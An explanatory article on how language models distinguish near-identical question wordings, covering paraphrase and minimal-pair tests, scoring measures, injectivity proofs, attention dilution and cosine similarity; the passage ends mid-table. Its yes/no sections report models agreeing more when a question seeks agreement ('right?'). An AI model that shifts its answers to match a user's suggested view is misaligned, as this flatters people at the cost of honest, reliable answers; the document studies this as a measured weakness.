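# How language models distinguish near-identical phrasings of a question, and the role of training frequency

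## What counts as nearly the same question, and how tests pair questions

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers (its parameters) until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. It answers questions the same way, since a good answer is a likely continuation of the question. People can ask the same question in many ways, but changing a single word can also make it a different question. A reliable model changes its answer when the change in wording matters and otherwise keeps it the same.

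Researchers study how well language models distinguish near-identical phrasings of a question by comparing the models' answers, measuring and altering the numbers inside the network while it processes a question, and counting how often a wording occurs in the training text. For all of this work, they must first choose which questions to treat as the same.

### From text to answer

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, used vocabularies of 8,192 to 81,920 entries. If "Australia" and "Austria" each have their own entry, as common names often do, the model receives two unrelated ID numbers, and the letters the names share have no direct effect.

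The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*, several dozen in a large model. A layer is a set of calculations that updates every list, using the lists of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is that token's *hidden state*. It represents the token in its context, so "capital" has different hidden states after "a country's" and "a company's". Because later tokens don't affect earlier ones, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of Austria?" have the same hidden states until the country's name.

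The *last-token state* is the hidden state at the final token of the prompt. The model uses its value at the top layer to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, P(next token | all tokens so far). The program picks one token, often the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process is called *next-token prediction*. A difference between two questions can change the first token of the answer only if it changes the last-token state.

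### Distance in wording and distance in meaning

"What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" are worded rather differently but have the same answer, Canberra. "What is the capital of Austria?" shares five of its six words with the first question, but its answer is Vienna. Similarity in wording is therefore a poor guide to similarity in meaning.

A *paraphrase* is a rewording that preserves enough of the meaning to keep the correct answer the same. A *minimal pair* is two texts that differ by one small edit that changes the meaning or the correct answer. The error on paraphrases is *over-separation*, which means giving different answers to two questions that mean the same thing. The error on minimal pairs is *under-separation*, which means giving the same answer to two questions that need different ones.

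| Pair | Wording | Meaning | Correct answers | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Australia?" / "Which city is Australia's capital?" | further apart | nearly the same | Canberra, Canberra | over-separation |
| "What is the capital of Australia?" / "What is the capital of Austria?" | one word apart | different | Canberra, Vienna | under-separation |

Similarity in wording and similarity in meaning are also independent in ordinary sentences. Wahle's thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025), pairs "Avoid procrastination" with "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which gives the same advice but shares no words with it. Deleting only the word "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice.

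A test should check for both errors. A program that answers "Canberra" to everything would pass a test for over-separation alone, and one that gives every new string of words its own answer would pass a test for under-separation alone. Some test designs check for both, including one from research on knowledge editing, where engineers alter a trained model so that it gives a new answer to a factual prompt. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) uses a paraphrase score, which measures whether the new answer also appears when the prompt is reworded, and a neighbourhood score, which measures whether the model still answers related but distinct prompts correctly. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) builds both kinds of pair from a single prompt. One edit replaces a word of the context with a very close synonym, which should leave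 the answer unchanged, and another changes "better" to "worse", which should reverse it.

### Why few rewordings are exact equivalents

There is no universally accepted definition of paraphrase among scholars, as *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) notes, and several of the definitions in use require only approximately the same meaning. Research on textual entailment uses a stricter standard, under which two texts are equivalent when a reader can infer each from the other. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) describes that standard but adopts a looser one, which accepts "quasi-paraphrases", or texts that convey a similar meaning in different words.

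The looser standard includes many pairs whose meanings differ slightly. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) lists "They were 9" and "They were around 10" as a type of paraphrase, along with pairs that swap a specific word for a general one. *Reluctant Paraphrase* describes such pairs more exactly, using possible worlds, that is, all the ways things might be. In every world where one sentence is true, the other is true as well. The reverse may also hold, but often one sentence commits its speaker to more. In Wahle's examples, "We met at the club" matches "We met at the nightclub" only if the club was a nightclub, and "Can you pass the salt?" works as a request although it is phrased as a question about ability.

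Even the two questions in the Australian pair differ slightly in meaning. "Which city" presupposes that the answer is a city, while "What is the capital" leaves the reader to infer that. The difference is harmless here but may matter in an exam question.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, used a language model to reword MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many academic subjects. In one version, the model replaced words with synonyms, with instructions to preserve meaning and technical terms. In another, it rearranged sentences while keeping the words. Across 23 models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points with the synonyms and 1.64 with the rearrangements. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on surface vocabulary. But in one of their examples, a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, the synonyms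 changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the theory's name, to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory well might hesitate over the new option because it no longer contains the name. (The original phrase is also far more frequent in print, which is a separate possible cause of lower accuracy.) Some of the 7.72-point drop therefore comes from damage to the questions, and the 1.64-point drop is probably closer to the effect of wording alone.

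A model should give the same answer to different phrasings of a question when the answer is settled. If it answers Canberra to one wording of a question about Australia's capital and Sydney to another, it has made a mistake. When a question asks for advice or concerns taste, the wording can properly change the reply, so a difference between two answers is not necessarily an error. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) states the usual, broader ideal, that a perfect model of the world would behave identically under logically equivalent phrasings. Few of the pairs that researchers use are logically equivalent in the strict sense. Identical behavior is also too much to ask if it means identical hidden states or identical probabilities for every next token. Wording carries evidence about who is asking, what they assume and how long an answer they want, and a model that discarded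 this evidence would be worse.

### Scoring the pairs

*Agreement* is the share of paraphrase pairs to which a model gives the same answer. The *flip rate* is its complement, the share of pairs in which the answer changes after an edit. When answers are free text, the scorer must also decide whether two answers match. *Exploring coherence of LLMs in multilingual question answering* describes a measure by Rabinovich and colleagues (2023) that relies on how similar the outputs are in meaning.

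A flip rate on its own can look like bias even when neutral edits change just as many answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question and kept the gender the same, 14.1% of the answers changed. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the experiment gives no reason to think that changing the gender affected the answers more than any other small edit would. They propose comparing every deliberate edit with a neutral paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. They also ran unchanged prompts repeatedly, because a model that samples its tokens at random can change its answer without any edit.

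The flip rate also misses changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model whose probability for "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Comparing the full probabilities before and after the edit catches such shifts, but it also counts many changes that no user would notice.

Careless scoring can also create false flips. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the question's content. When a rigid rule scored the answers, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When a second language model judged whether each answer was right in substance, most of that variation disappeared. Hua and colleagues infer that models are less sensitive to phrasing than is commonly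 believed. Their check by human annotators only partly supports this. Across six tests, 73% of questions received the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template, and that share rose to 48% on the hardest science test.

*Paired accuracy* is the share of question pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. Unlike agreement and the flip rate, it depends on whether the answers are right. It can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy and can't be calculated from ordinary accuracy alone. Suppose a tester has 100 riddles and an altered version of each that needs a new answer. If the model solves 85 originals and 50 altered versions, it gets 15 originals and 50 altered versions wrong.

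- If these errors never fall on the same pair, they spoil 65 pairs, and 35 remain in which both answers are right.
- If every pair with a wrong original also has a wrong altered version, the errors spoil only 50 pairs, and 50 remain.

Paired accuracy can lie anywhere from 35% to 50%. With accuracies *a* and *b* on the two halves, the general bounds are

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ paired accuracy ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

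If errors on the two halves were independent, paired accuracy would be 0.85 × 0.50, or 42.5%. When a paper publishes only the two averages, readers can't tell whether the errors are independent. Paired accuracy also shows under-separation most clearly, because a model that gives the same answer to both members of every minimal pair can reach 50% ordinary accuracy but has a paired accuracy of zero.

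### Rewording yes/no questions

Questions with a yes or no answer make wording effects easy to count. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reworded such questions in four ways and put them to several open-source and commercial models. They substituted synonyms or antonyms, added an expression that seeks agreement (like the English "right?"), or added a stronger one. Many models answered "Yes" more often when the question sought agreement. Antonyms were particularly likely to make the models' answers inconsistent.

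That weakness fits the distinction between the two errors, because replacing a word with its opposite normally reverses the correct answer without changing the fact in question. A model that answers "Yes" to both "Is the shop open?" and "Is the shop closed?" has under-separated the questions. An earlier version of the work, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (2025), compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before and after each rewording. It found the inconsistency already present after pre-training, when a model has learned only to continue text, and reduced it by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. The 2026 study adds that post-training, which turns such a model into an assistant, does not fully remove some of these tendencies.

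Other studies disagree about the direction of the bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) put each question in five phrasings and found that models lean towards "no", whereas people tend to lean towards agreement. The yes/no format may explain part of the disagreement. Huang (2026) points out in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that the "no" in a yes/no question is a verdict, a particular word and the last option, so a shift towards it could come from any of the three.

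The age of the models also matters. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models, including frontier releases from autumn 2026, about 20 personal decisions such as what to name a cat. Parikh asked each model about both options in every decision so that its own preference cancelled out. Compared with the plain question "Is Luna the better choice?", the tagged version "Luna is the better choice, right?" raised agreement slightly in some older models, by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 in Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered it by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Whether the tag raises or lowers agreement depends partly on the plain question. When Parikh instead used "Should I go with Luna?", which models approve more readily, the tag lowered agreement in both old and new models.

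Comparing versions of the same sentence avoids the problem. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by 27.3 points on average, and raised it in 103 of the 106 models, so one word can still greatly change the newest systems' replies. It is less clear whether it should. The questions are matters of taste, "right?" implies that the speaker has decided, and "maybe?" can weaken the claim to say only that Luna might be the better choice. By the definitions above, these pairs are not paraphrases. But newer models do not seem to be reacting to the user's opinion itself, since almost every model agreed more when the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the plain question.

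### One case, dozens of questions

FramingQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers), holds the facts still and varies only what the user asks about them. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, collected 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated household robotics, and domain experts settled the correct answer to each. In one legal case a user wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and does not know whom to name in the action. The correct category is "courts", and one of the wrong ones is "consumer". A model might meet the following questions:

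- "Is this a courts question?" (yes)
- "This is not a courts question, correct?" (no)
- "Is this a consumer question?" (no)
- "This is not a consumer question, correct?" (yes)

Other versions end in "right?" or point to a detail of the case that makes the wrong category tempting, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the closed store. The benchmark has 54,756 questions. Kim and colleagues tested nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on the text-based ones.

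On the yes/no questions, the models scored between 52.4% and 61.0%, while always answering "yes" would score about half. Kim and colleagues also computed a strict pair score, which is harsher than paired accuracy. A model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question naming the correct category and every question naming one particular wrong category. These scores ranged from 1.0% to 8.3%. No model correctly answered all the questions about any single case.

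The zero is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because a case has about 63 yes/no questions on average, and a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right in only 4% of cases. The pattern of errors is more informative. Mistral 7B got every question whose correct answer was "yes" right in 30.8% of cases, and every question whose correct answer was "no" right in 0%. A habit of saying "yes" would produce this pattern, and a model with that habit under-separates plain and negated questions. Microsoft's Phi models were less prone to it. Some of these questions are awkward for people too, since answering "yes" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" might mean "yes, it is one". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* calls its own "don't you agree" phrasing ambiguous. Still, negation also had a large effect in a study of legal interpretation,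 *Prompting from the bench* (2025), where adding a negation to a question about agreement moved the judgments of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 44 points and those of its instruction-tuned version by 46.

That objection does not apply to the multiple-choice half of FramingQA. The model picks one of four categories, and the correct choice is the same whichever category the question names, so a change of answer is over-separation. Mistral 7B chose correctly 87.9% of the time when the question named the right category and 27.5% when it named a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%, and within each model family the larger models were generally less affected by misleading questions.

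Kim and colleagues then asked whether the errors were spread evenly over the cases. If the errors had been independent, Llama 3.1 70B would almost never have answered all the multiple-choice questions about a case correctly, but it did so in 31.1% of cases. Its average accuracy over all questions was 58.8%, so in the remaining cases it was still right roughly 40% of the time. The model therefore answered correctly under every tested wording in some cases, while in many others its correctness depended on the wording. Ignorance alone is a poor explanation for the mixed cases, because the model answered some versions of the question correctly.

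All nine models are small or mid-sized by the standards of late 2026, and they had to answer within 8 or 16 tokens, which left no room to reason first. FramingQA also uses wordings that push towards an answer, and gentler rewordings can have much weaker effects. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on dilemmas about what to protect first, such as whether to rescue an unframed watercolour or a spaniel in a waterproof coat from the rain. Another model rewrote 285 prompts in natural English, and two judges rejected any rewrite that failed a criterion. On the remaining 262, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the living subject first. This result describes averages, so individual answers may have flipped in both directions and cancelled out.

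## Whether different wordings always produce different internal states

A model can begin its answers to two questions differently only if the questions' last-token states differ. It isn't obvious that they always do, because several operations in a network can give the same output for different inputs. *Layer normalisation*, which keeps the numbers in a hidden state at a manageable size, subtracts their mean and divides by their spread, so it turns (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into the same list. *Attention*, which brings information from earlier tokens into a token's state, takes a weighted average, and different sets of numbers can have the same average.

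Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that these losses almost never produce a *collision*, meaning two different prompts with exactly the same last-token state. An *injective* function is one without collisions. Other researchers have proved that the states of two different prompts can come extremely close. Both results can be true because two states can differ by too little for the rest of the network to use the difference.

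### The injectivity theorem

Let r(*s*; θ) be the last-token state at the top layer for a prompt *s*, where θ stands for all the model's parameters. For two different prompts *s* and *s*′, define

h(θ) = ‖r(*s*; θ) − r(*s*′; θ)‖²,

the squared distance between their states. The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. The proof holds the two prompts fixed and works out for which parameters this happens.

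A transformer, the network design behind most language models, is built from sums, products, exponentials and similarly smooth functions. These are *real-analytic*, which means that a power series gives their exact value near every point. Combining real-analytic functions gives another one, so h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The function max(0, *x*), which some networks use, is not real-analytic and is zero on half of the number line.

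A single setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts rules out "zero everywhere". "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of Austria?" both end in a question mark, so attention has to carry the difference to that last token. If the parameters make the question mark attend almost entirely to the country's name and copy its information, the last-token states differ. So h is not zero everywhere, and the parameters that make this pair collide have measure zero. (Prompts with different last tokens are easier, since the network can pass the last token through.) There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the collision sets of all the pairs together still have measure zero.

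Before training, developers set the parameters at random, usually from a continuous distribution such as a bell curve. The probability of landing in a set of measure zero is then zero. Training might still steer the parameters into that set, so the last part of the proof deals with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error L:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the step size. This map is real-analytic as well. Outside a set of measure zero, it can stretch or bend a small region of parameter space but can't flatten it to zero volume. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is therefore still zero, whichever training examples each step uses.

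The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, real-analytic components, random starting parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, and step sizes between 0 and 1. An engineer can deliberately build a model for which its conclusion fails, for instance by giving two vocabulary entries the same vector. Tokens that are very rare in training can end up with nearly identical vectors by accident, as a later section describes. Ordinary training also departs from the assumptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer but excludes training that clips values or updates the parameters at low precision. Strictly speaking, a computer's parameters always lie on a finite grid, where arguments about volume don't apply.

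The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random parameters, so injectivity is not evidence that a model understands how two questions differ. Injectivity also doesn't force a model to treat paraphrases as different questions, because later calculations can produce the same answer from different states.

### Collisions and prompt recovery in trained models

Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, drawn from 100,000 prompts in Wikipedia and other collections of text and code, to look for collisions, where two prompts produce the same internal state. They tested models from six families: GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4 and TinyStories. No pair of states was within 0.000001 of each other, the threshold they set for a collision. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last.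 Some of this growth probably occurs because the numbers in the states get larger with depth, as von Strauss found.

Randomly sampled prompts are rarely near-identical. A harder test used the 10 prompts with the closest states, each extended with every possible next token. For Gemma 3 1B, which has a large vocabulary, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. But the prompts in each pair differ in their last token, which feeds directly into the last-token state, so the test is less informative about the Australia and Austria questions, where the difference comes earlier.

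Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token fixed, finds the second the same way, and continues to the end of the prompt. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

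At each step, SIPIT identifies the newest token from that token's own state, so its success doesn't show that anyone can recover the whole prompt from the last token's state alone. The theorem implies this is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

Even with the states at every position, a search can miss the right token when the differences between states are small. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) adjusted a vector until it reproduced the target state, then looked for a matching token nearby. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search that checked more candidates. The errors were mostly frequent function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours. SIPIT made no errors on a shared set of 100 prompts, so the states did contain the information that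 the weaker search missed.

### How far apart is far enough

Computers round numbers, and rounding can merge two states that are very close. The *margin* m of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between any two of their states. von Strauss proves that no two states can merge if rounding moves each by less than m/2, because the two shifts together are smaller than the distance between the states. Larger errors can merge the closest pair. For the 100,000 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, the margin at the top layer is 0.620, so the states would stay distinct if rounding moved each by less than 0.31.

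von Strauss then rounded the stored hidden states of several models. With 8 bits per number, there were no collisions among the sampled prompts. With 4 bits, which allow about 16 different values, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. This rounding was deliberately crude, with one scale for a whole layer, so a single very large number made the steps coarser for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they stored a model's parameters in 4 bits. The two results are consistent, because a network with coarsely rounded parameters can still compute its hidden states in much finer steps.

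For a change of wording to change the answer, the difference between the internal states must survive rounding, and the remaining calculations must turn it into a different answer. Two states are *distinct* if they are not identical, and *usably distinct* if they are far enough apart for later layers and finite-precision arithmetic to act on the difference. Suppose a change of wording lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.95 to 0.94. The states are distinct, but the most probable answer is the same. This is correct if the two wordings are paraphrases, but it is under-separation if they are a minimal pair, which should get different answers.

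### How attention dilutes a changed word

At each layer, attention gives the last token a weighted average of vectors from all *n* tokens:

*a* = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. If an edit moves one token's vector by a distance *d*, it moves the average by that token's weight times *d*. When attention is spread evenly, every weight is 1/*n*. One changed token among 20 then moves the average by 5% of *d*, and one among 10,000 moves it by 0.01%.

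Trained models can concentrate their attention. They compute a score for each token and weight it in proportion to the exponential of that score. A token that scores 10 points higher than all the others gets about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as much weight as any other token.

| Tokens in the prompt | Weight of one token, even attention | Weight of a token that scores 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 99.9% |
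| 10,000 | 0.01% | 69% |
| 10 million | 0.00001% | 0.2% |

A model that has learned to pick out the decisive word loses almost none of that word's information in a short question and can still find the word among 10,000 others. But if the difference in attention scores has an upper limit, a long enough prompt will dilute the influence of any single token.

Dilution matters more when numbers are stored with few digits. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.008, apart. A shift of 0.05 in this range survives rounding, while a shift of 0.0001 usually disappears. If a hidden state had 4,096 such numbers and each shifted by 0.0001, about 50 would still round to a different value. The two states would be distinct, but the difference would be hard to tell from rounding noise.

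A token's position also affects how much it is diluted. Under *causal masking*, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The second token averages over two tokens and the third over three, so a change in the first token greatly alters the first few states. At the next layer, the last token averages over all of these altered states. With even attention, the indirect contributions from a change at position *i* add up to

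(1/*n*) × (1/*i* + 1/(*i*+1) + … + 1/*n*)

of the original change. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, this is about 0.00098 for the first token and 0.00001 for token 9,001.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, derived a general bound on a token's influence on the last token's state by adding up all the routes between them through the layers. Earlier tokens have many more of these routes than later ones. In one test, Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a long string of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" at about 300 digits, but did considerably better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first digit.

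Barbero and colleagues' bound treats the attention weights as fixed, but training can reverse the advantage of early tokens. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, changed digits in a string of zeros and asked models to continue it. Changes near the end affected the next token most, and early changes had almost no effect. An early token has more routes to the last-token state, but the learned weights determine how much information each route carries. Barbero and colleagues expect training to favour recent tokens, which are often the most useful for predicting the next one.

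### When long prompts become almost indistinguishable

Barbero and colleagues call the extreme case of such closeness *representational collapse*. They compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once. They prove that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the sequence lengthens, provided that positional information fades to zero with distance.

Researchers asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a string of ones, with and without an extra one. At about 50 digits, the difference between the top-layer states was near the limit of machine precision. The correct counts differ by one, but once rounding makes the states identical, the model cannot distinguish the two questions. The states converged more slowly when the digits varied. In a related copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

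Pasten and colleagues object that standard models don't meet the condition about fading position. Their *continuity theorem* doesn't require it. For every tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ greater than zero such that if two prompts of equal length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, their next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. The fraction depends on the model and on ε but not on the length of the prompt. The theorem covers models whose position information stays within fixed bounds, including those that use the widely used rotary method.

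The theorem's practical relevance depends on the value of δ, which it does not specify. If δ were 0.001, a one-token change would be within that limit only in prompts of at least 1,000 tokens. In "What is the capital of Australia?", replacing the country's name changes one of about seven tokens, or 14%.

Pasten and colleagues tested several models on a string of 190 zeros. Changing one zero to a one never altered the next token. This fits the theorem, but another zero is still a sensible continuation, so the result isn't evidence that the models made a mistake.

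Their second test has a clear right answer. They wrote 100 Python functions in two versions, identical except for one token that introduced a syntax error, and asked whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered differently in 21% of the pairs, and Phi-4 in none. Both models failed to distinguish most pairs, but a model that can't recognise syntax errors would fail on code of any length, so dilution need not be the cause.

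A change to the attention formula gives better evidence for dilution. Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the prompt's length, which counteracts the growing number of competing tokens, made models markedly more sensitive to changed digits in the string of zeros.

### Answers that depend on every token

A model can put most of its attention on a single decisive word, but some questions have many decisive words. The standard example is PARITY, the task of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, where changing any digit reverses the answer. By contrast, the answer to FIRST, the task of reporting the first digit, depends only on that digit.

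*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) compares such tasks by their *average sensitivity*, which is the number of digits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length *n*. This is *n* for PARITY and 1 for FIRST. For deciding whether most digits are ones, it grows roughly like the square root of *n*, because a single digit matters only when the count is nearly tied.

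When attention spreads across all the digits, each one has little effect, so a network that computes PARITY must amplify tiny differences. It can do this with large parameters or with layer normalisation, which magnifies differences when it divides by a very small standard deviation. Hahn and Rofin prove that, on sufficiently long inputs, even tiny random changes to such a network's parameters substantially change its output. Solutions this brittle occupy isolated points in parameter space, which makes them hard for gradient descent to find. In networks trained on strings of 4 to 30 digits, the brittleness of PARITY solutions increased with length. Solutions for the less sensitive functions were orders of magnitude less brittle, and their brittleness hardly increased with length.

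The theorem applies in the limit of very long inputs and covers networks without causal masking, which today's chatbots use. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found a similar difficulty in small networks with causal masking. On strings of only eight digits, five training runs reached between 49.7% and 59.1% accuracy on their own training examples, where guessing gives about 50%. They attribute the failure to training, since networks of this general type can represent PARITY. The details of training must matter too, because some of Hahn and Rofin's networks learned the task on longer strings.

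Many everyday questions are closer to FIRST. In the question about Australia, the country's name largely decides the answer, although the model must first locate the name. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, small networks learned to retrieve an item from a position named in the prompt, at every length up to 256. But large pretrained models, answering without intermediate reasoning, became unreliable at the same task as the lists grew, so a particular chatbot may not reliably do what its architecture can learn to do.

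A chain of negations is more like PARITY, since each additional "not" reverses the meaning. Intermediate steps make such questions much easier. If a model records after each token whether the count so far is odd or even, each record depends only on the previous one and the new token. Hahn and Rofin found that brittleness stayed low with this method even at lengths of around 300. In Altabaa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with reasoning enabled solved most task settings, including PARITY, up to length 128.

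### Questions of ordinary length

The injectivity theorem applies to prompts of every length a model accepts. The collapse and continuity theorems, and Hahn and Rofin's result, describe what happens as inputs grow, but none of them gives a length at which an ordinary question would be affected. Repetitive strings can cause problems after a few dozen tokens, as they did for Gemma, but a typical question contains varied words. Dilution is therefore unlikely to explain why a model gives the same answer to two 20-token questions that need different ones, since attention could have carried the decisive word to the last token at nearly full strength.

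However, the relevant length is that of the whole prompt. If a user attaches a 10,000-token contract and asks a short question about it, changing one word in the contract may barely affect the last-token state unless the model singles out the clause containing that word.

Similar words can also be hard to tell apart for reasons unrelated to the prompt's length. "Who is the president?" and "Who was the president?" differ only in tense. Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*, tested whether a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a network's internal numbers, could distinguish "is", "are", "was" and "were". They applied it to the vectors that attention averages. In the later layers, the probe was close to 100% accurate on a modified model whose layers could also draw on vectors from earlier layers, but much less accurate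 on a standard model with about a billion parameters. The modification did not consistently make the four words easier to distinguish in the hidden states, so the standard model's weakness may lie more in what attention passes on than in what the hidden states contain.

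## How similar the internal states of near-identical questions are

Two different questions almost never produce exactly the same last-token state, but their states can be very close or far apart. The state for "What is the capital of Australia?" would be closer to the state for "Which city is Australia's capital?" if a model arranged its states by meaning, and closer to the state for "What is the capital of Austria?" if it arranged them by wording. Researchers have found that models do some of both, in a mixture that changes from layer to layer. The usual measure of similarity can be near its maximum even for two texts on unrelated subjects, so these results are easy to misread.

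### Cosine similarity and the part that all states share

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. For two lists *u* and *v* with *d* numbers each,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*_d*v*_d) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

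Two hidden states can have a high cosine similarity because of a component that every state in the model shares, even though that component can't distinguish one text from another. For example, the states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. If every state starts with 10, removing that number leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

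Real models have large shared components of this kind, a property called *anisotropy*. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), the average cosine between two texts was between 0.93 and 0.97 in DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model, but only 0.3 to 0.5 in SBERT, which is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The final summaries of ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had a mean cosine of 0.9999. The mean cosine fell to 0.453 when the researchers instead averaged the model's outputs across tokens.

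Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the problem to a few positions in the list. The cosine is a sum with one term for each position, so they could calculate each position's contribution, and they found that a handful of "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarity of any two tokens. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews several remedies, such as removing the strongest shared directions, rescaling every dimension to the same spread, and comparing ranks instead of raw values. These remedies correct the measurement, but the model may need the large numbers in the rogue dimensions, since removing such dimensions from BERT, an older language model, makes it perform worse.

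Whether a cosine is high also depends on the number of dimensions, as *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) points out. The cosine of two random directions in *d* dimensions typically differs from zero by about 1/√*d*, which is 0.25 for 16 dimensions but only 0.016 for 4,096. The most useful baseline for comparing two questions is the average cosine between unrelated questions at the same layer of the same model. For example, a cosine of 0.96 between two paraphrases would be unremarkable in DeBERTa but notable in SBERT.

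### Turning a question into a single vector

A seven-token question has seven hidden states at every layer, but researchers usually need one vector for the whole question. Most either average the seven states or use only the last one.

The average states of near-identical questions are close partly because the questions often start with the same words, and the states for those words are identical. The questions about Australia and Austria differ only at the country's name, so if each has seven tokens, five of the seven states in the average are the same. Changing the first word would alter all seven. The similarity of the averages therefore depends on where the wording changes as well as on how the change affects the meaning.

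The last-token state doesn't have this problem, but it is a less complete record of the sentence. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3, mainly by averaging the states of several tokens or joining them end to end. When they informally tried last-token states, they saw similar patterns but a weaker signal. Averaging is probably better for finding out what information a model has about a sentence. The last-token state is more relevant to the model's answer, because the model computes the answer's first token from it.

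### Paraphrases against distractors that share words

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states follow meaning or *lexical overlap*, which is how many words two texts share. It used triplets of an anchor text, a paraphrase of the anchor, and a distractor that shares most of the anchor's words but has a different meaning.

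| What the distractor changes | Anchor | Distractor | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Justin Fleming was originally from | Andrew Durante is originally from | Justin Fleming was native to |
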